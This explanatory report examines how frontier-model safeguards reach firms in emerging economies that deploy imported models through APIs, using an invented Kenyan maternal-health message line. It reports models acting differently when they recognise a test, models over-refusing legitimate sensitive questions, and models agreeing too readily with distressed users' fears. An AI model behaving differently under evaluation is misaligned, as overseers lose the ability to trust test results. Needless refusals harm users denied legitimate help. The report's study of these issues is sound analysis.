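# How AI safety practices transfer to firms deploying imported frontier models

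## Imported models, the firms that deploy them, and what it means for safety to transfer

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train these models and sell access to them. Banks, clinics, start-ups and public agencies in low- and middle-income countries (emerging economies, for short) build products on models they had no part in making. Most of these organizations never hold a copy of the model. Their software uses an application programming interface (API) to send text over the internet to servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and to receive text back.

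The developer also does most of the safety work. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests, tests it before release and monitors for misuse afterwards. The firms that buy access, and their regulators, can rarely repeat this work, so they need to know how much of it still protects people when the model answers a patient in Kisumu or a borrower in Dhaka.

### From the developer to the person affected

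*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the industry as a network of organisations. One organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and the recipient is downstream. The researchers started from 36 model providers, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and ended with about 9,700 organisations. The map is densest around the large providers and leaves out private deals, so it probably misses many of the links that matter most to a small buyer abroad. Companies also hold several roles at once. OpenAI, for example, does research, sells models and runs its own chatbot.

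To illustrate the roles with an invented example, suppose a Kenyan non-profit runs a maternal-health message line. Pregnant women and new mothers text questions in Kiswahili, and a model that a US company trained writes the replies. The non-profit buys access to the model through a cloud company. It has written a system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), and two nurses take over the conversations that its software flags. The table shows what each party could typically see and change.

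| Position | In the invented message line | Can see | Can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer (vendor) | The US company | Training data, the model's internals, its own test results and, as far as contracts allow, traffic on its servers | The model, its safety training and filters, the versions on sale, who may buy |
| Cloud reseller | The cloud company | Accounts, billing and, as far as contracts allow, traffic on its machines | Which models it offers and where, any filters it adds |
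| Deployer | The non-profit | Its system prompt, users' messages, the replies, whatever the vendor publishes | The system prompt, its own checks, the choice of model, when a nurse steps in |
| User | The woman who texts | The reply | Her question, and whether she acts on the answer |
| Affected person | Her baby, or a sister she is asking for | Often nothing | Usually nothing |

Control over the model is at the top of the table, and knowledge of the local setting is lower down. Even skilled outsiders lack that control. Masakhane, a community of researchers on African languages, translated two English test sets into six African languages and ran OpenAI and Anthropic models on them through the companies' online services. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the team saw only the models' inputs and outputs, and the providers could have ended its access. The non-profit in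 Kenya would see no more than that and would have less time to examine it.

The deployer may be unable to see parts of the chain. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias and system prompts, points out that every organisation in the chain can add its own instructions, often without the others knowing. If the message line began to give worse answers to teenage mothers, the non-profit could not easily tell whether the cause was its own prompt, somebody else's, or the combination.

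In ordinary usage, a deployer is an organisation that builds a model into a product or service and offers it to its own users. The EU's AI Act draws the line a little differently: a provider "develops an AI system and places it on the market", or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system "under its authority". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) uses the Act's definitions to sort out responsibility in real incidents. Under them, the non-profit could plausibly be both provider and deployer, since it offers its own service on top of a model it bought.

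A deployer can also use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, contrasts closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which customers reach through a paid API, with open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Kimi, which they can modify and run on their own computers. A deployer that downloads a model gains much of the control a vendor would otherwise have, and also becomes responsible for filtering and monitoring. Munga reports that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models. The developer of Sunflower, a Ugandan multilingual model, started from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work, partly because Gemma's smaller versions need less computing power and fit on phones. The two routes overlap because hosting companies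 also sell access to open-weight models through APIs.

### How many people and firms use imported models

The broadest current figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given quarter. It uses data from its own software and adjusts for device share, internet access and population. In the second quarter of 2026, the share was 28.8% in what Microsoft calls the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported in September. That gap of 12.6 percentage points is up from the 9.8 points that Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives for the first half of 2025. Electricity, internet access and digital skills explain part of the gap. By Microsoft's count, 48.2% of people in the South have basic digital skills, compared with 70.1% in the North.

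Averages for the South hide a wide spread. South Africa reached 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online, when Thailand stood at 12.4%. Some of the least developed countries were below 10% in Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, which also found lower use where low-resource languages dominate, as in Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access. (A low-resource language has little digital text for training and testing models, however many people speak it.)

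AI usage figures depend on which population is counted. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares its headline figure with another major report's 8.7% for the same country. The 97.5% is the share of online adults who said they had used at least one AI tool in the past month, so it excludes Kenyans who are offline.

Traffic data show more clearly where foreign products are already used. According to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), middle-income countries produced over 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025, while low-income countries produced less than 1%. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam were among the top users.

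These are all counts of people, most of whom probably open a chatbot directly. There is less evidence on how many firms run a product on somebody else's model. The World Bank puts deliberate adoption by firms at 8% even in advanced economies, and lower in developing ones. For Africa, *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of AI start-ups that found about 63 in South Africa, 59 in Kenya, 57 in Nigeria and 16 in Egypt. These companies don't build foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt); they connect existing applications to APIs. The numbers are small, but one product can reach many people. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Bets* describes a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp in Ghana that produced a year's learning gains in eight months at five dollars per student, and a Kenyan start-up that put its tool for small merchants inside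 the M-Pesa mobile-money app.

The evidence on governments consists more of cases and arguments than of counts. Sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly 6 million health workers, and *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* (George, 2026) argues that shrinking aid budgets make AI attractive to public institutions, with health an obvious place to start. Its main example is a five-year health agreement between Kenya and the United States worth about $2.5 billion. Kenya shares aggregated health data under the agreement and the US gains access to Kenyan health information systems, so a ministry in that position depends on its partner for much more than a model.

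### Why few countries build their own

The United States has produced 62% of all notable AI models, by the World Bank's count. The only middle-income countries that have produced any are China (13%), India (0.2%) and Argentina (0.1%). Training a frontier model takes specialised chips, data centres, electricity and a lot of money. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) cites a directory that lists 4,438 data centres in the United States and about 260 in all of Africa, and puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion for 2025. Few governments could match that with public money. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) says high public debt leaves governments in much of the developing world little room for costly AI industrial policy, and regards adopting the technology as the opportunity still within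 reach.

Buying is not always possible either. In June 2026, Gorsky observed in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* that developers were restricting their most capable models to a small group that included no African government, network operator or university. Based on the developers' own forecasts, Gorsky expected comparable models without such restrictions to spread within six to twelve months, far sooner than any African country could train one.

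Importing countries should not all be treated alike. Cai and Guan group the states of the Global South by their capacity and by what they want from AI policy. One group, which includes India, Brazil and two rich Gulf states, seeks technological and regulatory autonomy. India has a large home market and its own digital public infrastructure, and Brazil has used its G20 presidency to press for rules that favour development. Pacific and Caribbean island states are at the other end of the range and rely heavily on regulatory templates from UNESCO or regional bodies. Most African Union members are in another group that puts development first.

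This difference matters for safety even though India and Brazil also import most of their frontier models. A vendor has a commercial reason to test its model in Hindi or Brazilian Portuguese, and a large state can pay its own testers. Fiji has neither advantage. Kenya, where the invented message line operates, is in between. It has an active start-up scene and a language that tens of millions of people speak, but no frontier developer.

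### The safety practices at issue

Developers' safety work on a frontier model falls roughly into six practices:

- **Safety training.** After a model has learned from a very large body of text, the developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good and bad answers, so that it tends to decline harmful requests and handle delicate ones with care. The effect is in the model's parameters.
- **Filters.** Separate programs, known as safety classifiers, check requests or answers and block or reroute the harmful ones. They run alongside the model on a server.
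- **Testing before release.** Staff and outside specialists put dangerous requests to the model, try to get round its safeguards, and measure how much it could help somebody with bad intentions.
- **Documentation.** The developer reports capabilities, test results and known problems in a system card (some developers call it a model card), and publishes rules on permitted use.
- **Monitoring.** Once the model is on sale, the developer looks for misuse and unexpected behaviour in the traffic.
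- **Incident response.** When something goes wrong, somebody has to receive the report, find the cause, change the model, filter or product, and warn other customers.

Each safety practice depends on a different condition where the model is used. Safety training has to work on messages unlike those in the training examples. Test results are more informative the more closely the test resembles real use. Monitoring for bad medical advice in Kiswahili requires a person or program that can recognise it.

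### Three tests of transfer

Asking whether safety "transfers" involves three separate questions: does the protection still work in the new setting, does the evidence for it still apply there, and can the deployer find and correct a failure?

Suppose a woman eight months pregnant texts the message line about a headache that will not go away and flashes of light in her eyes, which can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that involves high blood pressure. Asked in English, the model tells her to go to a hospital at once. For this protection to transfer, the model has to do the same when she writes in Kiswahili mixed with English words and texting abbreviations, and the advice has to be usable if the nearest hospital is two hours away. Transfer also depends on whose idea of harm the developer trained the model on. Carnegie Endowment (2024) cites a 2020 survey of 214 initiatives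 on AI ethics, governance and social good, 58% of which came from Europe and North America, and warns that supposedly universal principles carry assumptions from richer places.

A safety score applies only to the questions, languages, model version and settings tested, and an average can hide poor results in some languages. In a made-up example, 95% of a vendor's test questions are in English and the model answers 99% of those safely, while the other 5% are in various other languages and it answers 80% of those safely. The overall score is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80, or about 98%. A firm whose Kiswahili message line receives 500 risky questions a month would expect about 10 unsafe replies based on that score. If the model did only as well in Kiswahili as on the non-English test questions, there would be about 100.

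A product that fails the evidence test may still be safe. The model may do very well in Kiswahili even though nobody has measured it. But the non-profit could not know that from the score, and even a good vendor test would miss some problems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that answers for an AI system may not know its risks. A supplier may keep what it knows to itself, probably for commercial reasons; it may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may come from how several suppliers' components interact, and appear only in use. The last kind is the hardest for a vendor to test for in advance, because the vendor does not have the finished product.

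The remaining task is correction, which means finding failures and fixing them. To find failures, the non-profit needs records of conversations, a reader who knows both Kiswahili and midwifery, and a way for women to complain. To fix them, it can rewrite its system prompt, add its own check or send more conversations to the nurses. It cannot retrain a model it reaches through an API, and it can change the vendor's filters only through the settings the vendor offers. It also has to notice when the model changes. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that a flaw in one model update can spread to many downstream products when the organisations involved communicate badly. The non-profit could in principle switch vendors, but *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how providers can lock customers in by bundling developer tools and specialised features with their models.

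A product can pass one of these tests and fail another. A vendor's filter might reliably block dangerous instructions in Kenya but also block a legitimate question about bleeding after birth, with no setting that lets the non-profit fix it. Or the non-profit might have no useful evidence from the vendor but have a nurse read every reply before it goes out. She would catch many errors that nobody had predicted, but reviewing every reply would remove much of the reason for automating the line.

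## Which protections reach a customer that connects through an API

An API customer gets the safety behaviour the developer trained into the model and the filters the developer runs on its servers, but not the instructions and features the developer built into its own chatbot. In Anthropic's measurements of its Claude models, the effect of this difference is a few percentage points for single harmful requests, but it can exceed thirty points in long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

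### One message through the layers

Suppose a woman writes to the Kenyan message line three weeks after giving birth. She has hardly slept, and she thinks her baby would be better off without her. The non-profit runs the line on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. If she had written the same message on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chatbot, the same model would have answered, but with more protections in place.

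| Layer | On claude.ai | Through the API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained behaviour | Included | Included, but the customer cannot inspect or change it |
| System prompt | Anthropic writes it | The customer must write its own |
| Safety classifiers | Included | Included, but the customer sees only the outcome |
| Monitoring for misuse | Included | Included, but the customer cannot see it |
| App features, such as age limits | Included | The customer must build them |

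The trained behaviour comes with the model on either route. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company trains every Claude model to notice signs of distress, respond with care, and point people towards helplines, professionals, or trusted friends and family.

On claude.ai, Anthropic's system prompt includes instructions not to suggest replacing self-harm with another physical discomfort, such as holding ice cubes, and to avoid precise diet figures when a user shows signs of an eating disorder. API requests don't include any of this text. The non-profit supplies its own prompt instead, and if that prompt covers only breastfeeding and clinic appointments, the model has no instructions about suicide when it answers the woman.

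The classifiers would do little for the depressed mother on either route. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers on a large scale to train a competitor). They are mainly meant to stop serious misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons development. A careless reply to her falls outside all of those areas, so the classifiers would probably let the request and the reply through.

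Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable-class models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through cloud companies, so that it can detect new ways to bypass its safeguards and attacks spread over many requests. It has promised to log every time a person looks at this data and not to train models on it. For the non-profit, this means a woman's message about her state of mind is stored abroad for a month by default. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the newest version, describes a planned alternative in which automated monitoring runs on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no retention.

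OpenAI has gone further in one respect. For GPT-6 Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring for misaligned behaviour (roughly, the model acting outside what it is authorised to do) across all external use in which the model operates tools. This monitoring would not cover a message line that only exchanges text. These systems also don't check whether advice on postnatal depression is good, so the non-profit still has to do that.

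The remaining layer of protection is part of the vendor's app. Claude.ai accepts only adults. Anthropic requires business customers that serve minors to add further safeguards, so the non-profit has to provide its own for a sixteen-year-old mother. OpenAI says Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than its predecessor, but an API request from the message line doesn't include the user's age unless the non-profit asks for it and passes it on.

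Improvements to an app don't necessarily reach API customers. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. Those figures are for ChatGPT, so a firm using a fixed API version of GPT-5 could not assume that its own product had improved.

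### The same model with and without the vendor's instructions

Anthropic ran its safety tests on Fable 5.1 both through the API with no system prompt and on claude.ai with a nearly final version of the app's prompt. The single-request tests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, not including Kiswahili. Anthropic counted a response as harmless if it did not help with the requested harm. The harmless response rate was 94.67% (±0.73) through the API and 99.53% (±0.08) on claude.ai.

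At these rates, about 533 of 10,000 harmful requests (5.33%) would get a harmful answer through the API, compared with about 47 (0.47%) on claude.ai. The table converts the card's results for four models in the same way. It also shows over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

| Model | Harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests, API | The same, claude.ai | Refusals per 10,000 harmless requests, API | The same, claude.ai |
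| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 533 | 47 | 0 | 34 |
| Opus 5 | 366 | 146 | 9 | 47 |
| Sonnet 5 | 333 | 80 | 59 | 154 |
| Fable 5 | 306 | 46 | 1 | 59 |

Every model gave more harmful answers without the prompt, but the size of the increase varied widely. Fable 5.1 gave about eleven times as many, and Opus 5 two and a half times as many. Every model also refused more harmless questions in the claude.ai configuration. These extra refusals are a small problem for a general chatbot. They would become a problem sooner on a maternal health line, which receives far more sensitive but legitimate questions, such as those about bleeding or medicines.

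The gap between the API and claude.ai is much larger in long conversations. To test such conversations, Anthropic's policy specialists described simulated users, including their aims and tactics, and another Claude model played them. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. For suicide and self-harm, the pass rate was 60% (±14) through the API and 94% (±7) on claude.ai. For child safety, it was 84% (±6) through the API and 100% on claude.ai.

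This had barely shown up in single-message tests. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 scored 99.30% on single messages through the API and 100% on claude.ai. A non-profit that tested twenty worrying messages one at a time would probably have found nothing wrong.

The 60% figure does not mean that the model encouraged suicide in the other conversations. Anthropic's reviewers found that it sometimes treated self-harm as a way of coping, by acknowledging that it can bring relief, or agreed too readily with a user's fears about seeking help. The same replies also discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. Such remarks could still do harm on the message line, where a woman who already expects the clinic staff to judge her might take the model's agreement as a reason to stay at home.

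A system prompt does not help everywhere. In long conversations about elections, the pass rate was 90% through the API and 88% on claude.ai, a difference well within the margins of error. The app's system prompt seems to make the most difference where Anthropic has written specific guidance on a known weakness.

Deployers can draw only limited conclusions from these tests. Anthropic ran them without safeguards it normally uses in production, including real-time probes (detectors that look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity) and later investigation of suspicious traffic. Some of these safeguards also protect API customers, and Anthropic reports that the safeguards reduced the weaknesses it found in long conversations. The grading was also deliberately strict. In one example, the model refused to name a dose for injecting a drug, then gave details on making the injection safer,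 which many health workers would call harm reduction. Illegal substances accounted for most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5.

The requests were also designed to be harmful, so the failure rate doesn't directly measure how the model handles ordinary traffic. If, for illustration, one in every thousand messages to the line were a harmful request, there would be 50 among 50,000 messages a month. At the tested rates, between two and three of those would get a harmful answer without a system prompt. Conversations with distressed women are probably much more common on such a line, which makes the 60% more relevant to the non-profit than the 94.67%.

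Models may also act differently because they recognise a test. In separate audits of Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 35% of transcripts. Cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the share rose to 43% for Mythos 5.2, and that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changes behaviour. The audits used different scenarios from the harmful-request tests, so the percentages may not apply to those tests.

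Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on November 9. The new version has its own system card. The 5.1 results remain useful because the pattern held across four models, but a firm choosing a model now should look up the figures for the version it will use.

### What the advice to API developers assumes

Based on the results of its child-safety tests, Anthropic encourages API developers to put safeguards in their system prompts. Its self-harm results also led it to encourage developers to apply protections comparable to those on claude.ai wherever users may be in distress.

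It makes sense to leave the prompt to the customer, because a pharmacist's reference tool has to discuss doses and a crisis charity needs different instructions from a tax adviser. Imposing claude.ai's prompt on every API request would break many legitimate products. But a developer who adds nothing gets the weaker configuration, perhaps without knowing that a stronger one exists.

To follow the advice, somebody at the firm has to find the relevant passages in a document of more than 200 pages and recognise that they apply. A maternal health charity would probably expect distressed users, but a lender might not, even though borrowers who fall behind can become desperate and may say so to its chatbot.

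The firm then has to decide what to write. Anthropic's specialists read the test conversations, noticed the model's tendency to describe self-harm as effective, and added language against it before launch, but this only partly solved the problem. A start-up with three engineers has nobody to do this work and may settle for an instruction to "be safe and supportive", which does not address the tendency.

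The non-profit could easily start by copying from the claude.ai prompt, which Anthropic publishes. It could use the passages on self-harm almost unchanged, but it would have to replace the American eating-disorder helpline with a service that a woman in Kenya can reach. It would still not know whether the wording works in Kiswahili.

### Moderation tools from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google also offer API customers tools for filtering content, but they divide the work between themselves and the customer differently. OpenAI provides a free moderation service, separate from its main models. A developer sends it text or an image and receives scores for categories such as self-harm, sexual content and violence. The service doesn't block anything, so the non-profit would have to write the code that sends it each incoming message, choose the score at which to act, and pass flagged conversations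 to its nurses.

Google builds adjustable filters into the Gemini API. According to its 2025 documentation, developers could set how readily the API blocks harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. The filters act on the probability that content is unsafe, not the severity of the harm. Developers could not turn off protections against the worst material, such as content that endangers children. The adjustable filters were off by default for newer models, so a firm that left the settings unchanged may have had less filtering than it expected.

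Moderation tools work better in some languages than in others. When OpenAI replaced its moderation model in September 2024, it reported that it had tested the new one in 40 languages and that results improved in nearly all of them, with some of the largest gains in Telugu, Bengali and Marathi. A large gain can still leave a low score, particularly where the earlier model hardly worked. OpenAI also listed languages in which the new model outperformed the old one's English results. The list included Spanish, Portuguese, Vietnamese and Indonesian, but no African language.

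For Model Armor, a separate filtering product on Google Cloud, Google listed nine tested languages in 2025: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. It warned that quality might vary in others. Based on those lists, a bank in Brazil could expect usable filters from either company, but the message line would have to test what a score means for text that mixes Kiswahili and English. Both companies revise these tools often, so a deployer should check the current defaults and languages before relying on them.

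### How safeguards change while the deployer's code stays the same

A developer's software specifies a model by name, such as "claude-fable-5". The name identifies the trained model, but the vendor can change the safeguards around it at any time.

Fable 5 is a good example because Anthropic changed its safeguards several times within months. At launch on June 9, 2026, requests flagged by its classifiers went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers broad so that it could release Fable 5 quickly, and most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. Fewer than 5% of sessions across all customers triggered a classifier, but the share could be much higher for a product used by pharmacists or laboratory staff.

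The first change came within two days. Anthropic had also restricted some requests about developing large language models, initially in a way that users could not see. After criticism, it replaced this restriction with a visible switch to an Opus model, which the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records under June 11. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, praises the quick reversal and quotes Anthropic's explanation that the classifiers would have to block more harmless requests for a while because people can get around visible safeguards more easily. API customers can appeal mistaken blocks through a form.

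Users don't always realise when safeguards cause a change in performance. In July, many people complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. Paddo (2026), a software developer, recounts in the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside testing firm found that the model itself had not changed, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A deployer in that position could waste days rewriting its prompt when the prompt was not the cause.

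In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the change cut the number of blocks by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could serve harmful ends. This was probably good news for a health product. But some questions that Opus 4.8 had answered in July went to Fable 5 in August, so a firm that had checked its answers in July would have checked the wrong model for those questions.

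Rerouting requests to the older model affects safety as well as quality, because that model has its own weaknesses. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on this fallback model.

With Fable 5.2, most Claude apps automatically send requests flagged for cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology to Opus 5. But API customers have to set up this rerouting themselves, as Anthropic explains on the product page. If the non-profit has not done this, a woman whose question about a medicine triggers the biology filter may get no useful reply. The non-profit would be wise to configure the fallback, record which model wrote each answer, and pass any unanswered questions to the nurses.

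Moving to a new model is a more visible change, because the developer usually has to change the model's name in its code. The firm can postpone the move but not avoid it, since vendors eventually retire old versions. Without the vendor's instructions, a newer model is not always safer. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests rose from 306 to 533 through the API with no system prompt, but stayed about the same on claude.ai, at 46 and 47. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 likewise reports a slightly lower harmless response rate than for Opus 5 on single requests, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. A deployer that follows news of the chatbot, or assumes that the latest version is the safest, could miss both changes.

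## What vendor documents tell a deployer, and what they leave out

A deployer can learn a good deal from the large US vendors' system cards about weapons, hacking and AI agents that exceed their instructions, but much less about how safely a model answers ordinary people in a particular language. Anthropic names the seven languages in its main safety test but publishes only one combined rate. Google reports multilingual safety only as a change from an earlier model. European law entitles some business customers to more information, but probably not a firm that serves only Kenyans.

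### Which languages the vendors name

Suppose the Kenyan non-profit wants to know how well each model it is considering works in Kiswahili. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on single harmful messages in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. That helps a clinic in Morocco and perhaps one in Senegal, but the list has no Spanish, Portuguese, Bengali or Indonesian, and no language native to sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic's description of its long-conversation tests, in which the model did much worse without claude.ai's instructions, lists no languages.

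Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic notes that Claude usually replies in the user's language and that its output quality varies by language. The capabilities chapter also includes two multilingual exams, one of them for Indian languages. Passing an exam in Hindi shows that a model understands the language, which it needs to do to answer safely, but it could still give a fluent and harmful reply.

OpenAI makes this distinction itself in *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which describes a safety classifier that firms can download and run. The company tested the classifier on exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages, including Kiswahili and Yoruba, but cautioned that the exam does not directly measure how well the classifier judges content. OpenAI therefore has Kiswahili test material, but not the kind the non-profit needs.

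OpenAI tests its main models on difficult conversations modelled on real traffic. It chose cases in which earlier models did not yet respond well, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These conversations probably include many languages, since people use ChatGPT almost everywhere. But OpenAI's account of these tests names none, so the non-profit cannot tell whether Kiswahili makes up 1% of the conversations or is missing altogether. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does name the languages of its refusal test, which include English, Spanish and Chinese.

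DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose open-weight models are popular abroad, has published results for many more languages. For its paper on the R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, it translated a set of safety questions into 50 languages and reported a score for each. The overall score was about 86% with DeepSeek's risk-control system and about 74% without it. A firm that downloads the model gets closer to the lower figure unless it builds its own filter. R1 is now an old model, and DeepSeek's newer ones may score differently.

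| Vendor and model | Languages named for the main safety tests | Form of the result | Settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Seven | One rate for all seven | No production safeguards; once with no system prompt, once with claude.ai's |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | None in the description of the tests | Rates by type of harm | No system-level safeguards |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash | "Multiple languages" | Change from Gemini 3 Flash | Described in the Gemini 3 Flash card |
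| DeepSeek, R1 | 50 | A score for each language | With and without the company's risk-control system |

### What an average can hide

Anthropic's rate of 94.67% through the API, with no system prompt, covers seven languages whose individual rates could differ widely. If the languages count equally and six of them score 98%, the seventh scores 7 × 94.67 − 6 × 98 = 74.69, or about 75%. About one in four harmful requests in that language would then get a harmful answer, compared with about one in nineteen overall. These individual scores are hypothetical, and all seven may just as well be close to 94.67%.

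The same calculation gives the lowest score any one language could have. If the other six scored 100%, the seventh would have scored 62.7% on the API, where the overall rate was 94.67%, and 96.7% on claude.ai, where it was 99.53%. The claude.ai rate is therefore fairly reassuring for all seven languages even without a breakdown, but the API rate is not. Both minimums assume that the languages had equal weight in the test. If one language made up only 5% of the test and everything else scored 98%, an overall rate of 94.67% would mean that language scored about 31%. The margin of error (±0.73) doesn't rule this out, because it measures the precision of the average, not the differences between languages.

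Fable 5.1 fell short of Opus 5 mostly on questions about illegal substances, so the drop between the models seems to come mainly from certain subjects, which is some evidence against a collapse in one language. But the comparison would not reveal a language that was equally weak in both models, and Anthropic does not say in its discussion of these results whether the seven languages differed much. Kiswahili was not in the test, so the average sets no lower limit on how well the model performs in it.

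The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on safety standards, advises against reporting of this kind. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends reporting results by language, type of harm and, where relevant, dialect or script, instead of collapsing them into one score. It also recommends reporting how often raters disagreed. The brief covers only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but the statistical problem is the same for self-harm or medical advice, where the case for secrecy is weaker.

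Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists multilingual safety as −2.6% compared with Gemini 3 Flash. This probably means fewer violations, since the company also states that safety improved overall. But if the number counts unsafe answers, a fall from 5% to 2.4% and a fall from 30% to 27.4% would both appear as −2.6%. A bank couldn't distinguish these cases from the figure alone, though it might accept the first model and would probably reject the second.

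A buyer also can't work out the level by adding up the changes from card to card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has the same entry, with a change of about 0.1%, but Google keeps revising its tests and warns that results in different cards are not directly comparable. Google does report that its staff reviewed the answers behind the losses on Gemini 3.5 Flash and found that nearly all were false alarms or not egregious. It also reports that a separate team of specialists attacked the model by hand and found no egregious problems.

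Keeping up with vendor documents also takes work. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card is seven pages long and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the evaluation method, safety policies and known limitations, and to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for the most severe risks. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists four successive Flash models dated between May 19 and September 2, 2026, and a card for Gemini 4 Argon from October. A firm that moves to Argon should check whether the new card still reports multilingual safety only as a change from an earlier model.

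### Settings, cheaper models and local harms

The vendors mostly test the bare model, and Anthropic also tests its own app. The non-profit will instead run the model with its own system prompt and checks, plus whichever of the vendor's filters apply to its account. Only the non-profit can test that combination. Results for the bare model are still useful because they show what could happen if the prompt, checks and filters fail.

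Monitoring also depends on which API the customer uses. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra for misaligned behaviour does not cover customers who connect through the Chat Completions API, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. Through the newer Responses API, the monitor can automatically pause some conversations, but for requests that keep no record of earlier steps, it can only send the customer an alert. A bank whose assistant can move money should check these limits before choosing an API.

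A buyer who chooses a model on price may also rely on the wrong figures. A start-up in Dhaka is more likely to choose one of OpenAI's cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, than Astra. OpenAI added both to the Astra card in an appendix three weeks after publication. When other AI models tried to talk them into helping with moderately serious violence, Astra refused 94.7% of the time, Sol 89.5% and Luna 77.0%. OpenAI had built these attacks to defeat its earlier models, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but the differences between the three are large. OpenAI also notes that some of Luna's good results may reflect a tendency to refuse too much, including legitimate requests, which would be a drawback on a line where women ask about bleeding.

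The health results show a similar difference. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI grades against doctors' criteria, Astra scored 58.3 out of 100, Luna 54.5 and Sol 53.2, after an adjustment for length. Sol scored 3.8 points less than its predecessor, which OpenAI links to much shorter answers. HealthBench's global health theme includes whether advice fits the resources available where the patient lives. That is close to what the non-profit needs to know, but the card's table gives only total scores. OpenAI corrected Astra's health figures on September 22 because it had misconfigured the tests, so anyone who copied the launch figures into a procurement file has the wrong numbers.

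Some of the vendors' tests touch on harms that matter more in poorer countries. In its child-safety tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 argued effectively against attempts to justify child marriage while acknowledging its causes. The bias tests focus more on the United States. Anthropic uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which covers social categories that matter to English speakers there. Fable 5.1 scored 100% on the questions where the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. That score is not evidence of how the model treats caste, which would matter to a lender in India, or names that suggest an ethnic group, which would matter to a lender in Kenya.

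For the most severe risks, whether an answer is dangerous can depend on the local setting. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with few controls on access to biological materials. An answer that poses little risk elsewhere could give meaningful help to an attacker there. Evaluators in California would need to know about this gap in controls to score the answer correctly.

### What outside reviewers found

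In April 2025, Fortune reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its safety documentation, and that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the information in the six-page model card that followed "meager". Google denied breaking its commitments. That November, the company included more information in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and said it hoped this would help developers build more responsible products on the model.

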